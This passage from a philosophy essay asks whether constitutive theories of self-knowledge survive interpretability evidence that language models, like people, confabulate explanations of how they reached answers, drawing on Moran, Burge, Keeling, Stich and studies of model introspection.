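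But a critic can avoid the limit to the present by asking the model before it adds. Suppose researchers ask a model how it is going to add 48 and 27, and it says it intends to add the ones and carry. They then ask for the sum in one word and trace how the model computes it. If the model doesn't carry, that alone wouldn't show that it had no such intention, since people often fail to do what they intend. But Wright holds that claims about attitudes such as expectation have to fit what a person later says and does. If the model announced column addition every time and never carried, it would be hard to believe that it had intended to, and a defender could no longer reply that the report was about the past.

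### Whether the model was describing itself

First-person authority fails here only if the model believed that it had carried the one. Writing "I carried the one" doesn't establish that it did, because a report can use "I" without otherwise being about the speaker.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism, and does so because a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They asked one of Google's Gemini models to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. They conclude that the report was not introspective, because by far the best explanation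 is that the model was imitating what people say about writing poems.

Comșa and Shanahan accept a different case as a minimal form of introspection. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and a model has no direct access to it. When they first asked a Gemini model to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. After they told it that it had one, and with the temperature set low, it judged from the consistency of its own replies that the setting was probably low. They count this as introspection because the setting affected the text and the text affected the report.

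Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard. Jack Lindsey, who was also the first author of the study of 36 + 59, requires four things of a model's description of its own state:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description causally depends on the state, so that it would have been different if the state had been.
- Internality: this influence does not pass through the text the model has already produced.
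- Metacognitive representation: the model has internally registered the fact about its own state, and does not simply put the state into words.

The temperature report fails the internality criterion because the model had to read its own output. A report can also be accurate without being grounded; for example, a model may correctly report that it is a transformer only because its developers trained it to.

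A self-report is "grounded" in Lindsey's sense when it depends causally on the state it describes. Wright calls avowals "groundless" in a different sense, because a person needs no evidence to say that she hopes the noise will stop. Her statement can still depend causally on her hope, and so be grounded in Lindsey's sense.

On the causal reading, the model's explanation fails the accuracy criterion, and Lindsey cites wrong descriptions of calculations as an example of such failure. But inaccuracy doesn't tell us whether the model was trying to describe itself, since a person with a poor memory also gives inaccurate reports about herself. Grounding is more informative. If the model would have written the same sentence whatever had happened in its circuit, the sentence is much like the claim to have read the poem aloud. We would expect this if the model learned the explanation by imitation,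 but nobody has tested it. The explanation gives no evidence of internality, because anyone who knew column addition could have written it from the two numbers and the answer, which were already in the conversation.

Claims about what a model meant to do can sometimes pass a test of grounding. In one of Lindsey's experiments, he put the word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 where it made no sense. In the next turn, the model said the word was an accident. But when he also inserted the activation pattern for "bread" before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. What it said about its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal states and not only on the text.

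The claim's accuracy is less clear, since the model hadn't chosen the word. But the inserted pattern could count as the intention, or as a replacement for it, in which case the model was right. Either way, the experiment was about which word the model meant to produce, so it doesn't show that a model can report which method it meant to use.

If the sentence about carrying was not grounded in this way, a defender can argue that the model never believed it had carried, so the false report does not undermine its authority. But the same argument would apply to a true report with the same origin, which then could not count as self-knowledge.

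A constitutive theorist also has reason to reject Lindsey's fourth criterion as a general test of self-knowledge. Suppose someone asks a woman whether she believes that 36 and 59 make 95, and she adds the numbers again and says yes. She has thought about the numbers and not her own mind, so she may never have formed a separate representation of her belief. On Moran's account, people ordinarily speak for their own beliefs this way. A model that answered this way could fail the fourth criterion and still know what it believes.

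## Whether the limit to attitudes is ad hoc

Defenders of a constitutive theory can accept that Claude 3.5 Haiku was wrong about how it got 95 if they limit the theory to attitudes. But this defence is weak if the limit is ad hoc, meaning that they added it to escape a counterexample and the rest of the theory gives no reason for it.

A pendulum shows the difference between an ad hoc limit and a principled one. The textbook formula for the time it takes to swing out and back is

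T = 2π√(L/g),

where L is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The formula is wrong for wide swings, so physicists limit it to small ones. This limit isn't ad hoc, because the derivation replaces the sine of the pendulum's angle with the angle itself, and the two are nearly equal only when the angle is small. But suppose a brass pendulum broke the rule, and someone replied that the formula had never covered brass. The derivation doesn't mention the pendulum's material, so that limit would be ad hoc.

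We can therefore ask whether defenders restricted their theories to attitudes before the evidence appeared, and whether their arguments imply that restriction. The second question matters more, because a restriction can predate the evidence and still be arbitrary.

The restriction is older than the evidence about the model. In 1994 Shoemaker already treated studying one's own brain as a third-person way of learning about one's mind. Moran (2007), in *Replies to Critics*, says that people have no special authority about how they exercise their skills. A cyclist may not know whether she steers by leaning or by turning the handlebars, and someone watching may know better. Adding small numbers in one's head is plausibly a skill of this kind.

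But evidence about humans was already available by then, and Nisbett and Wilson had distinguished mental contents from mental processes in 1977. Sophie Keeling, a philosopher who thinks people do have special access to their reasons, observes that even those who accept privileged access to some mental facts doubt that it extends to the causes of attitudes. Those who doubt this may have good arguments, or they may have learned from psychologists which claims to avoid. So the dates show only that nobody invented the restriction to deal with language models.

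### What revising a belief requires

Burge's argument about critical reasoning is a promising source of a principled limit because it starts from what rational people have to do. Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, reconstructs it roughly as follows.

1. Rational agents have an obligation to satisfy certain norms, such as the norm that beliefs should conform to the evidence.
2. Satisfying some of these norms requires reasoning critically about one's attitudes.
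3. Nobody can reason critically about her attitudes unless she can know them non-empirically, which means that her knowledge doesn't get its justification from evidence about herself or from a reliable inner mechanism.
4. If rational agents have an obligation to do something, they can do it.

Therefore rational agents can know their attitudes non-empirically.

The argument gives rational agents only the self-knowledge that critical reasoning needs. The third premise becomes false if we replace "attitudes" with "the mechanisms that produce attitudes". A juror who realises that the evidence of guilt is weak can stop believing that the defendant is guilty without knowing anything about how her brain stored that belief.

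Shoemaker's argument from revision has the same limit. He says that a rational being must be sensitive to "the contents of one's belief-desire system" to remove inconsistencies from it. Only contents can be inconsistent. The belief that the library is shut conflicts with the belief that it is open, but a pattern of firing neurons doesn't conflict with anything, except by realising a belief that does. Moran treats this as a difference in levels of description. Nerves and muscles make running possible but don't run, and a runner can know that she is running even if she is wrong about her nerves.

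Moore's paradox gives the same result. It is absurd to say "The sum is 95, but I don't believe that it is," but sensible to say "The sum is 95, but I have no idea how my brain worked it out," which is true for most people.

A defender therefore has good reason to exclude mechanisms. But limiting the theory to attitudes excludes every process that produces an attitude, including those a person could give as her reasons, and nothing said so far justifies that.

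### What a belief rests on

When Ana found the library open, she questioned her belief about the day rather than her belief about the opening hours, because the first had much weaker support. If she had known her beliefs but not her reasons for them, she would have seen the conflict without knowing which belief to give up. The argument that rational people must know their beliefs therefore seems to show that they must also know their reasons.

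To see what this would add, consider what someone claims when she says "I believe that p because q", with q as her reason:

- that she believes that p;
- that she believes that q;
- that her belief that p rests on her belief that q.

Under the attitude restriction, the thesis covers what she says she believes, but not what she says about one belief resting on another.

A defender can reply that Ana didn't need to know which evidence her beliefs were based on. She only had to know what evidence she had and judge what it supported. Suppose a juror, Maya, believes the defendant is guilty, and the evidence against him is a witness's statement and a fingerprint. When the witness admits to lying, Maya has to decide whether the fingerprint is enough, but she doesn't have to work out which piece of evidence had convinced her.

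This is a good reply about that one decision, but Maya may have trouble later. Suppose the witness had convinced her and the fingerprint had played no part. She decides that the fingerprint is enough, and says it is why she believes he is guilty. The next day the laboratory withdraws the fingerprint. Maya now sees that she has no good evidence, but she may go on believing he is guilty, since her belief never rested on the fingerprint.

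Burge describes a juror in a similar position. The juror realises that his evidence is weak but still believes the defendant is guilty, so he has to find some way to make his reasons effective. In Gertler's version of the case, he repeatedly imagines the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime until the belief fades. Burge says that in critical reasoning, seeing that a belief is unjustified removes it immediately, so the juror is not reasoning critically. A person who is regularly wrong about what her beliefs rest on would probably end up in the juror's position quite often.

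Critical reasoning, as Burge understands it, also seems to require knowing one's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes it as reasoning in which a person is aware of her reasons as reasons, and she can't evaluate them until she knows what they are. If Burge's argument shows that people have whatever self-knowledge critical reasoning needs, it should show that they know their reasons too.

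Gertler's own account suggests a way to resist this. She compares the jurors with a marine who has lost an arm and is learning to use a prosthetic one. Before his injury, when he saw a superior officer, he simply saluted. Now he has to think about flexing a biceps that is no longer there, so that the mechanical arm will rise. She defines the difference as follows:

S occupies the agential position on φ-ing, relative to reasons R, if and only if S can φ directly on the basis of R.

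Here φ-ing can be any action, including giving up a belief. Gertler uses the definition to argue that critical reasoning is compatible with empirical self-knowledge. The definition doesn't require S to know that R moves her, so a defender of the attitude restriction could say that a rational person has to be moved by good reasons but doesn't have to know which reasons move her.

But a critic can say the same about attitudes. Ana could check the date without thinking about her own beliefs. If rational revision requires only that she be moved by good reasons, she doesn't need to know her beliefs either. If it also requires her to review her beliefs and their grounds, she has to know her reasons too. Either way, the argument from revision doesn't support a thesis about attitudes alone.

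Shoemaker's argument from self-blindness does better, because it gives a principled ground for limiting the thesis to attitudes. Imagine that George knows his own beliefs in the ordinary way but is blind to his reasons for them. If someone asks why he believes that it is raining, he will cite the best evidence of rain he has, and he will usually be right. When something other than evidence has led to his belief, he will give a plausible reason and be wrong, as the shoppers apparently were about the stockings. So it seems possible for a rational person to be at least partly blind to her reasons. But this doesn't help to justify the limit if the argument fails for beliefs too, as its critics think.

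### "Why do you believe that?"

Moran and Boyle would say that this separates a person's knowledge of her beliefs too sharply from her knowledge of her reasons. Moran (2004) explains in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* that a person is entitled to answer questions about her beliefs by thinking about the world only to the extent that her reasons actually determine what she believes. If they do, thinking about those reasons also makes her aware of what her belief is based on.

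Boyle applies this to the question "why?". Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, quotes him as saying that someone who reasons "P, so Q" is normally in a position to know that she believes Q and something about why she believes it. For example, a pupil who thinks "6 and 9 make 15, so the sum ends in 5" doesn't have to investigate where her conclusion came from, because she has just drawn it from the premise.

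But this only explains how people know their reasons when they have reasoned. Moran accepts that most beliefs either never reach consciousness or arrive "from we know not where". When he looks around his kitchen, he can't help believing that various things are there. He still counts the belief as under rational control, since he might not form it if he had learned that he was in an experiment with unreal images. Most adults' belief that 3 and 2 make 5 is similar. They could defend it, and might even reconsider it given some extraordinary reason, but they didn't reach it just now by thinking "P, so Q".

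For such beliefs, the question "why do you believe that?" may have no answer of the kind Boyle describes. Moran allows that a person can run out of answers without any defect in her self-knowledge. Someone who ate a whole cake, knowing she would regret it, can explain that it was delicious. If a friend then asks why she ate it despite overwhelming reason not to, she may have nothing more to say.

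Keeling prefers a slightly different account, in which a person learns why she believes something by considering what reasons there are for believing it. This method works when the reasons she finds are the ones that led her to believe it, but produces a confabulation when they aren't, as with Maya and the fingerprint.

### An obligation to give one's reasons

Keeling thinks confabulation nevertheless supports the idea that people have special access to their reasons. On her view, people have a rational obligation to explain their attitudes by citing their motivating reasons, and to know that these are their reasons rather than merely guess correctly.

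Suppose someone says that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua, and a friend asks why she believes it. She could say that she read it on a reliable website. "No reason" would be a bad answer, and so would an account of how her visual system processed the patterns on a screen. It would also be strange if she said "a reliable website says so, although that's not my reason". That answer cites good evidence, so the friend must want to know what her belief is actually based on, not just what would justify it.

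Keeling allows exceptions. People needn't give reasons for cravings, for instance, or remember what first convinced them of something they have believed for years.

She argues that this obligation helps to explain three facts about confabulation.

- People who confabulate tend to cite motivating reasons and not mere causes. In Hall and colleagues' survey, a participant defended a reversed answer by saying that nobody should have to get hurt. She didn't say that her parents had drummed this into her.
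- They confabulate even when nobody is listening. In studies by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, participants wrote down reasons for their attitudes although the researchers had told them that no one would ever read them.
- They wrongly ascribe motivating reasons to themselves more readily than to other people.

Keeling acknowledges that nobody has directly tested the claim about other people. She relies partly on a study in which participants described a recent conflict with someone close to them. They cited more motivating reasons and fewer mere causes for their own behaviour than strangers did when explaining the same behaviour. But that study was about actions. In another experiment, researchers told one of two test-takers that she had done well and the other that she had done badly. The person with the good result tended to rate the test more highly. Once participants were told about this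 tendency, they were more likely to see it in the other person's judgment than in their own.

People might confabulate because they are embarrassed to say "I don't know", but that doesn't explain why they do it in private. Or they might explain themselves by the same kind of inference they use for other people. Keeling objects that they should then make the same kinds of mistake about themselves and others. A defender of this view could say that people are misled by extra evidence about themselves, such as their own thoughts. But in a follow-up to the experiment with the test, researchers gave some participants a report of what the other person had been thinking, and those participants were still about as likely to think his test result had biased him.

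According to Keeling, people confabulate because they want to have met the obligation. If they have no motivating reason to report, this desire biases how they treat the evidence. For example, a shopper gives weight to the fact that sheerness would be a good reason for liking a pair of stockings, and ignores that she can't remember thinking about sheerness before she chose.

Keeling argues that if people systematically take themselves to be under this obligation, the simplest and most charitable view is that they are. Agentialists such as Moran and Boyle would predict such an obligation, so Keeling concludes that confabulation gives us some reason to accept their view, and with it the idea that people have a distinctive way of knowing their reasons.

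Keeling's explanation of confabulation is plausible, but this conclusion needs more support. People might feel obliged to give their reasons because others constantly ask for them, whatever access they have to those reasons. The step from obligation to ability is also doubtful. Burge assumes that rational agents can do whatever they are obliged to do, but Keeling's confabulators have no motivating reason to report, so they can't meet the obligation to give one. Either the obligation doesn't apply in such cases, or people can have obligations they are unable to meet. If the second is true, the obligation doesn't show that anyone has the access needed to meet it. Keeling accepts that people may know their own minds no more reliably than they know other people's, as long as they know them in a different way.

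In her doctoral thesis, *Knowing Our Reasons*, Keeling (2018) makes the stronger claim that anyone who has a motivating reason is necessarily in a position to know that she has it, although people can have attitudes that they are not in a position to know about. If she is right, the restriction to attitudes excludes motivating reasons, to which people have more secure access than they have to their attitudes. Shoppers who chose a pair for no reason are not counterexamples, because they had no motivating reason to know about. But the claim does not rule out crediting oneself with a reason one doesn't have, as the shoppers seem to have done.

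### When giving reasons misleads

Krista Lawlor's "Elusive Reasons" (2003) raises a problem for anyone who, like Moran, thinks that we can gain authority over our attitudes by giving reasons. Bortolotti's *The Epistemic Benefits of Reason Giving* sets out the argument in these steps.

1. If giving reasons for one's attitudes contributes to first-person authority over them, people who have had the opportunity to analyse their reasons should have that authority.
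2. Participants in experiments who have had this opportunity systematically fail to show it.

Therefore giving reasons doesn't contribute to first-person authority.

The evidence for the second premise includes a 1980 study of people who had been dating for a few months. The researchers asked some of them to complete sentences beginning "I date X because…" and others to complete sentences beginning "I date X in order to…". The second wording prompts people to treat the relationship as a means to something else. People given that wording reported more negative attitudes to their partners, and tended not to predict that they would live together or marry. They didn't seem to realise that the question had influenced them. In a later study with a follow-up interview, people who had given reasons predicted the future of their relationships less accurately than people who hadn't.

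If Lawlor is right, extending the thesis to reasons could weaken it even for attitudes. A person who looks for her reasons may come to report an attitude that doesn't represent what she thinks.

Bortolotti replies that the participants may have known their attitudes. Someone who has just written about what she gets out of a relationship may really believe, for the moment, that it won't last. The belief is poorly founded and may soon change, but she can still know that she has it. To show that she lacked authority, the researchers would have to show that she didn't have the belief when she reported it, and poor predictions don't show that.

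Bortolotti also denies that authority over an attitude requires knowing why one has it. If it did, she says, people would need formal training in scientific psychology to know their own minds. She thinks giving reasons is valuable even when they are not the reasons that first led to the attitude. It makes people more aware of the attitude and connects it with their other attitudes, which may reveal a conflict that leads them to revise one of them.

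Her reply supports the attitude restriction, but one of her examples raises a difficulty for it. A woman intends to stay in the pub until closing time because she wants her friends' approval, though she doesn't recognise how much this matters to her. She says she is staying because she is having a good time. If the reason for an intention helps determine which intention it is, then by getting her reason wrong she also fails to know her intention. Bortolotti suggests that a defender of authority could say that the woman has two intentions with the same content, and that she forms and knows the second when she gives her reason.

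This problem seems less serious for beliefs. If one person works out that 36 and 59 make 95 and another remembers it, they believe the same thing. But defenders who apply the thesis to intentions, as most do, have to explain how a person can know what she intends while being wrong about why she intends it.

### Three positions on scope

Suppose that a language model is a rational subject. It believes that 36 plus 59 is 95, and that its reason for believing this is that 6 plus 9 is 15 and the carried 1 brings the tens to 9. In fact, its belief doesn't rest on this reasoning at all.

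If the thesis covers only attitudes, the model has made no relevant mistake. It is right that it believes the sum is 95, and presumably right that it believes 6 and 9 make 15. Its mistake is about whether one belief rests on the other. A defender of this position has to give up the argument from revision, since that argument either covers reasons too or doesn't require self-knowledge at all. She also has to accept that a rational subject could know everything she believed and be wrong about every one of her reasons. Such a subject wouldn't know which beliefs to reconsider when one turned out to be false, so it is hard to see her as fully rational.

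Alternatively, the thesis could cover attitudes and reasons but not mechanisms. This version fits the argument from revision better, but it makes the model's mistake relevant. If the model made such mistakes systematically, a defender could no longer reply to the critic that the mistakes were only about processes.

The constitutive theorist could limit the damage to her view by adopting only transparency for reasons, as Keeling's thesis suggests. A subject who had a motivating reason could then always know it, but might also credit herself with reasons she didn't have. If 95 simply came to the model, as 5 comes to an adult who adds 3 and 2, the model had no reason that it failed to know. The theorist would have to give up authority over reasons, but the human evidence gives her grounds to do so, since rational adults apparently also credit themselves with reasons they didn't have.

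She would also need a new way to exclude mechanisms. Whether one belief rests on another depends at least partly on what causes what. Once the thesis covers some causal facts, she can't exclude the rest just because they are causal. She could say that a reason, unlike a mechanism, is something the subject takes to support her belief, but she would then have to say when a state inside a network meets that description.

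The third option is to treat self-knowledge as a norm, something that rational subjects ought to have but may lack. Moran calls conformity to transparency an achievement and a normative requirement, and denies that logic guarantees it. Barnett's *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox* discusses several versions of such a norm for beliefs and rejects them all. The strongest requires anyone who believes that p to know that she believes it, while the weakest only forbids her to believe that she doesn't. A similarly weak norm for reasons would forbid her to think that her belief rests on something it doesn't. The model broke this norm when it cited carrying, but it could have complied by saying that it didn't know how it got the answer.

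A norm can explain what is wrong with a confabulation without ruling confabulation out. But it is much weaker than the constitutive thesis, because a norm can relate two distinct facts. People ought to keep their promises, for example, but making a promise and keeping it are distinct. An inner-sense theorist could accept the norm and say that people meet it through their inner sense. And since mistakes don't refute a norm, its defenders need other evidence for it. Many cite Moore's paradox, but Barnett argues that it doesn't support the norm.

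Barnett suggests that anyone who thinks rationality requires knowledge of one's beliefs should perhaps say the same about other mental states, since limiting the requirement to beliefs would otherwise be arbitrary. A defender of the norm would likewise have to explain why it covers attitudes but not reasons.

Moran defends more than a norm. He thinks we can't understand someone as a believer unless we assume that her reasons can determine what she believes, even though this capacity is fragile and imperfect. On this view, a model whose reasons never determined what it believed might not have beliefs in the relevant sense, and then its false explanations wouldn't count against a thesis about believers. But anyone who defends the thesis this way needs evidence, apart from the false explanations, that the model's reasons never determine what it believes. Without that evidence, excluding the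 model would be ad hoc.

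## Where attitudes end and mechanism begins in a network

Restricting a constitutive theory to attitudes protects it only if the steps of the model's addition were not attitudes themselves. Lindsey and colleagues label those steps "the sum is near 92" and "the sum ends in 5", and both labels fit easily after "the model judged that". If the model did judge that the sum was near 92 and then explained its answer without mentioning this, it may have been ignorant of one of its own judgments. In that case, a defender of the theory could no longer reply that the model was wrong only about a mechanism.

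The published dialogue doesn't show that the model was unaware of making an estimate. The researchers asked for a brief explanation, and people leave things out when they explain themselves briefly. Nobody asked the model whether it had made an estimate. If someone did and the model said no, a defender of the constitutive theory would need a reason to deny that "near 92" was ever a judgment.

### Three accounts of belief

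According to Jerry Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987), a woman believes that it is raining if she has an inner representation that means "it is raining" and that plays the causal role of a belief. If the same representation played the role of a desire, she would want it to rain. The "near 92" feature has something like a meaning, since it is active for sums in a certain range. Its role is less clear, because it makes answers near 92 more likely and so could be read either as a belief that the sum is near 92 or as an instruction to say a number near 92. Lindsey and colleagues describe some features close to the output as instructions, such as "say a number ending in 5".

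A different problem in their study distinguishes between the two readings. The model completed "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards saying 9, but because the context showed another step, they also triggered features that used the 9 to reach 27. A state that can lead the model to say 9 in one context and 27 in another is more like the information that the sum is 9 than an instruction to say "9". Lindsey and colleagues report no comparable finding about "near 92".

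On dispositional accounts, such as Eric Schwitzgebel's in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), believing something means having a suitable range of tendencies to act, reason and feel. Someone who believes that there is milk in the fridge will tend to look there when she wants milk, and to feel surprised if she finds none. Her internal processes matter only because they give her these tendencies. A model that gives 95 as the sum would presumably also agree that the sum is near 92, because 95 is near 92, and so would a model that added in columns. On this account, then, the model may well believe that the sum is near 92, and it can say so. Its explanation leaves out a fact about the process, which is that an estimate helped to produce the answer.

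On interpretationist accounts, a subject has the attitudes that an interpreter would ascribe to make sense of what it does. In Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), the interpreter assumes that the system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If this works reliably and for a wide range of behaviour, the system has those beliefs and desires. To predict the answer 95, an interpreter only has to suppose that the model understood the question, can add and aims to answer correctly. Also supposing that it judged the sum to be near 92 would help predict only unusual errors, such as an answer wrong by exactly ten. But predicting those errors relies on how the network works, and Dennett distinguishes this from treating the network as a believer.

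So "near 92" threatens the attitude restriction mainly on an account like Fodor's, and how serious the threat is depends on what role we require a state to play before it counts as a belief.

### Information that is not belief

Stephen Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that many inner states carry information and help to produce beliefs without being beliefs. He calls them subdoxastic. One of his examples is grammar. English speakers can tell at once that "Himself likes John" is wrong, but most couldn't state the rule it breaks. Some linguists think speakers' minds nevertheless store the rule.

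Stich distinguishes subdoxastic states from beliefs in two ways. People have no conscious access to subdoxastic states, whereas they can usually say what they believe if someone asks. Subdoxastic states are also largely isolated from inference. Suppose a linguist believes that if a rule r is correct, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believes r, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if her language system stores r and she doesn't believe it, she won't draw the conclusion, even though the stored rule affects every sentence she speaks.

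Gareth Evans similarly holds, in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), that a belief has to be available for many different projects. A rat that has been ill after eating a certain food may avoid it from then on, but the state behind this avoidance has no other effect on its behavior. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous can avoid it, warn her friends about it or serve it to an enemy, depending on what else she believes and wants.

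The lookup feature for 6 and 9 seems at first to pass this test, because it evidently isn't tied to arithmetic problems. Besides "calc: 36+59=" and the citations of *Polymer*, Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of costs that rise by a regular amount and in a list of astronomical measurements. Each measurement in the list lasts 38 or 39 minutes, and one starts at minute 6, so the model predicts that it will end at minute 45.

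But the feature does the same job in all of these texts. It supplies the last digit of a sum, just as a spelling checker only checks spelling whether it is run on a letter, a recipe or a contract. Other parts of the network must first detect that the text requires addition and identify the numbers to add. Stich and Evans instead require that a single piece of information be able to combine with others to support conclusions on unrelated subjects. The 9 in (4 + 5) * 3 comes closer to this, since the model used it for a further step, but that step was also arithmetic.

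Researchers could test more directly whether the estimate "near 92" works like a belief. They could tell a model to name a fruit if 36 + 59 is more than 80 and a colour otherwise, and then suppress the features for the size of the sum. If the model switched from fruits to colours, its estimate would have combined with an arbitrary instruction, as beliefs do. They would have to check that the suppression hadn't caused the switch by changing the exact answer, because the model could also follow the instruction using 95. Nobody seems to have done this. On the published evidence, "near 92" looks subdoxastic, or below the level of belief, because it helps to select one answer and has no other known use.

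A defender might express this by saying that "near 92" is subpersonal. Dennett distinguished personal from subpersonal explanations in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). If someone asks why a man pulled his hand off the stove, "because it hurt" is a personal explanation, since it is about the man and what he felt. An explanation of how signals travelled along his nerves to his arm muscles is subpersonal, since it is about his parts. Constitutive theories concern the personal level, because they are about what a subject believes and can answer for. But the distinction doesn't determine which level a given state belongs to, so the defender still needs a criterion such as Stich's to classify "near 92" as subpersonal.

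### True by definition

A defender of a constitutive theory makes her thesis trivial if she counts only reportable states as attitudes. Reportability is the first of Stich's marks, and it is the obvious criterion to choose because it excludes the model's estimate, which the model apparently can't report. The thesis would then be only that a rational subject can know about those of her states that she can know about, and no discovery about people or models could count against it.

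Suppose an astronomer in 1800 claims that all planets are visible to the naked eye. When someone discovers Neptune, he replies that it is too faint to count as a planet. He can use the word that way, but then his claim was never about how bright planets are.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, find that tasks they call "automatic" don't depend on a certain set of reportable states. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not depending on those states. If we adopted that definition, their finding would be true by definition too.

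A better reply to the circularity charge is to define attitudes by their role in inference alone. On this proposal, an attitude is a state with content that can combine with the subject's other attitudes in reasoning and in guiding action, whether or not she can report it. The claim that rational subjects know their attitudes is then substantive, because a subject could have such a state without knowing it.

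A person's mental state can have one of the two marks without the other. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured them still notices that they look unequal, but she doesn't infer that one is longer. This impression is accessible to her but largely isolated from her reasoning, and few people would call it a belief that the lines differ. So inference seems to be a better guide than accessibility to what counts as a belief.

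Beliefs that people don't know they have would count against the thesis. The recruiter who preferred Tim had negative associations with Arya's ethnicity. If these only made her seem less confident to him, they were isolated, and the defender can classify them as subdoxastic. But if they also combined with his other beliefs to shape his plans for the team and his advice to colleagues, they amounted to a belief by the inferential criterion, and he didn't know he had it. The defender would have to say that he wasn't fully rational, and would need other evidence of this.

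Evans's demand also suggests an argument for self-knowledge. If someone has the concept of belief and can use the information that it is raining for any purpose, she can use it as Shoemaker's George does, to say whether she believes that it is raining. This argument isn't circular, because it derives self-knowledge from the role of beliefs in reasoning.

But it supports less than constitutive theorists want. It doesn't establish authority, because it doesn't rule out that she takes herself to have beliefs she lacks. It also makes the move from "it is raining" to "I believe that it is raining" a further step, which could fail. Alex Byrne, who isn't a constitutive theorist, defends a view of this kind in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018). A constitutive theorist could insist that being able to reason with a belief requires being disposed to take this step, but that would put self-knowledge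 back into the definition.

### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence on whether reasoning and reporting use the same states in language models. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model than the one that added 36 and 59. For each layer, they estimated how a small change in the network's internal state would affect what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts, so that the result reflects a general readiness to say a word and not its use in one context. If h stands for the list of numbers at some point in the network and J for the average effect, the words that the model is poised to say are those with the highest values in

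lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

Here W is the network's own table for turning its final list into a score for every token, norm rescales the list, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table of rates of change. Each token has its own direction in the network's internal space, and a state belongs to the "J-space" if it is a combination of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. The J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity.

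The name "global workspace" comes from the theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's researchers developed the study partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues ask only which states the model can report and reason with, and take no position on whether it has subjective experience.

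When researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". The same kind of swap also changed reasoning that the model did not write out. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

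They also tested whether one state could serve several purposes, which is close to what Evans requires. When they replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, each answer changed to fit China. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a passage in Spanish. The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

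These results fit Stich's distinction surprisingly well. The state the model reported was also the one it reasoned with, while its skill in writing Spanish depended on something else. A defender of constitutive theories who uses inference to distinguish attitudes from mechanism can therefore say that, at least in this model, the belief-like states are also the reportable ones.

These results may be biased because the researchers began with states that the model could report and then looked at what else those states did. The defender needs evidence of the converse, that the states used in reasoning are reportable, and one of the researchers' experiments provides some. They used a separate method to find how the model represents unspoken steps such as "spider", and split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part gave the answer that fitted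 the new step in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part, although it was much larger, did so in 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers prevented it from affecting the J-space. However, all of these problems had intermediate steps that a researcher could name, so the experiment doesn't test reasoning with information for which the model has no word.

A model may be able to say "spider" without believing that it is thinking of a spider. Words such as "thinking" sometimes, but not usually, appear in the lens beside the content, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the J-space contains representations of the model's own states or only more accessible representations of the world. Moran thinks that people speak for their beliefs by considering the world, so on his view accessible information may be enough. Shoemaker requires a belief about the belief, which the lens doesn't clearly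 reveal.

### Could a model be self-blind?

If reporting and reasoning depend on the same states, removing one without the other should be hard. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active J-space directions in a wide band of layers, the model could still classify text and answer factual multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on problems with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. A narrower suppression made its descriptions of its own experience detached and mechanical. This is roughly what Shoemaker would expect, since he denies that a subject could lose access to her own mind and remain fully rational.

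But an inner-sense theorist can point to another result. The researchers identified a small group of attention components that copy J-space content from one position in the text to others. When they switched these off, the model correctly reported a concept they had inserted into its activity only 9% of the time, down from 54%, while its ordinary predictions changed at only 5% of positions. The model largely lost the ability to report an earlier state but otherwise behaved much as before, as if the researchers had damaged a monitoring mechanism.

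To decide between these readings, we would need to know whether the damaged model could still reason through several steps, which the study doesn't report. If it could, it would resemble a self-blind subject, at least about its earlier states. If its reasoning failed too, we would still face Parrott's objection that two things can depend on a common cause without being the same thing.

### The sum that nobody looked up

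Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to longer calculations, though not to 36 + 59. As Claude Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in the lens one after another. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers confirmed that the model used the intermediate results by replacing them. Replacing 42 with 63 moved the model towards 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 moved it towards 133 (63 × 2 + 7).

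In the first addition, by contrast, replacing the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, and the 21 appeared in the J-space already computed. The researchers conclude that the model added 4 and 17 outside the J-space, then made the result available for the next step. Nisbett and Wilson drew a similar distinction in people, who may be aware of an intermediate result but not of how they reached it.

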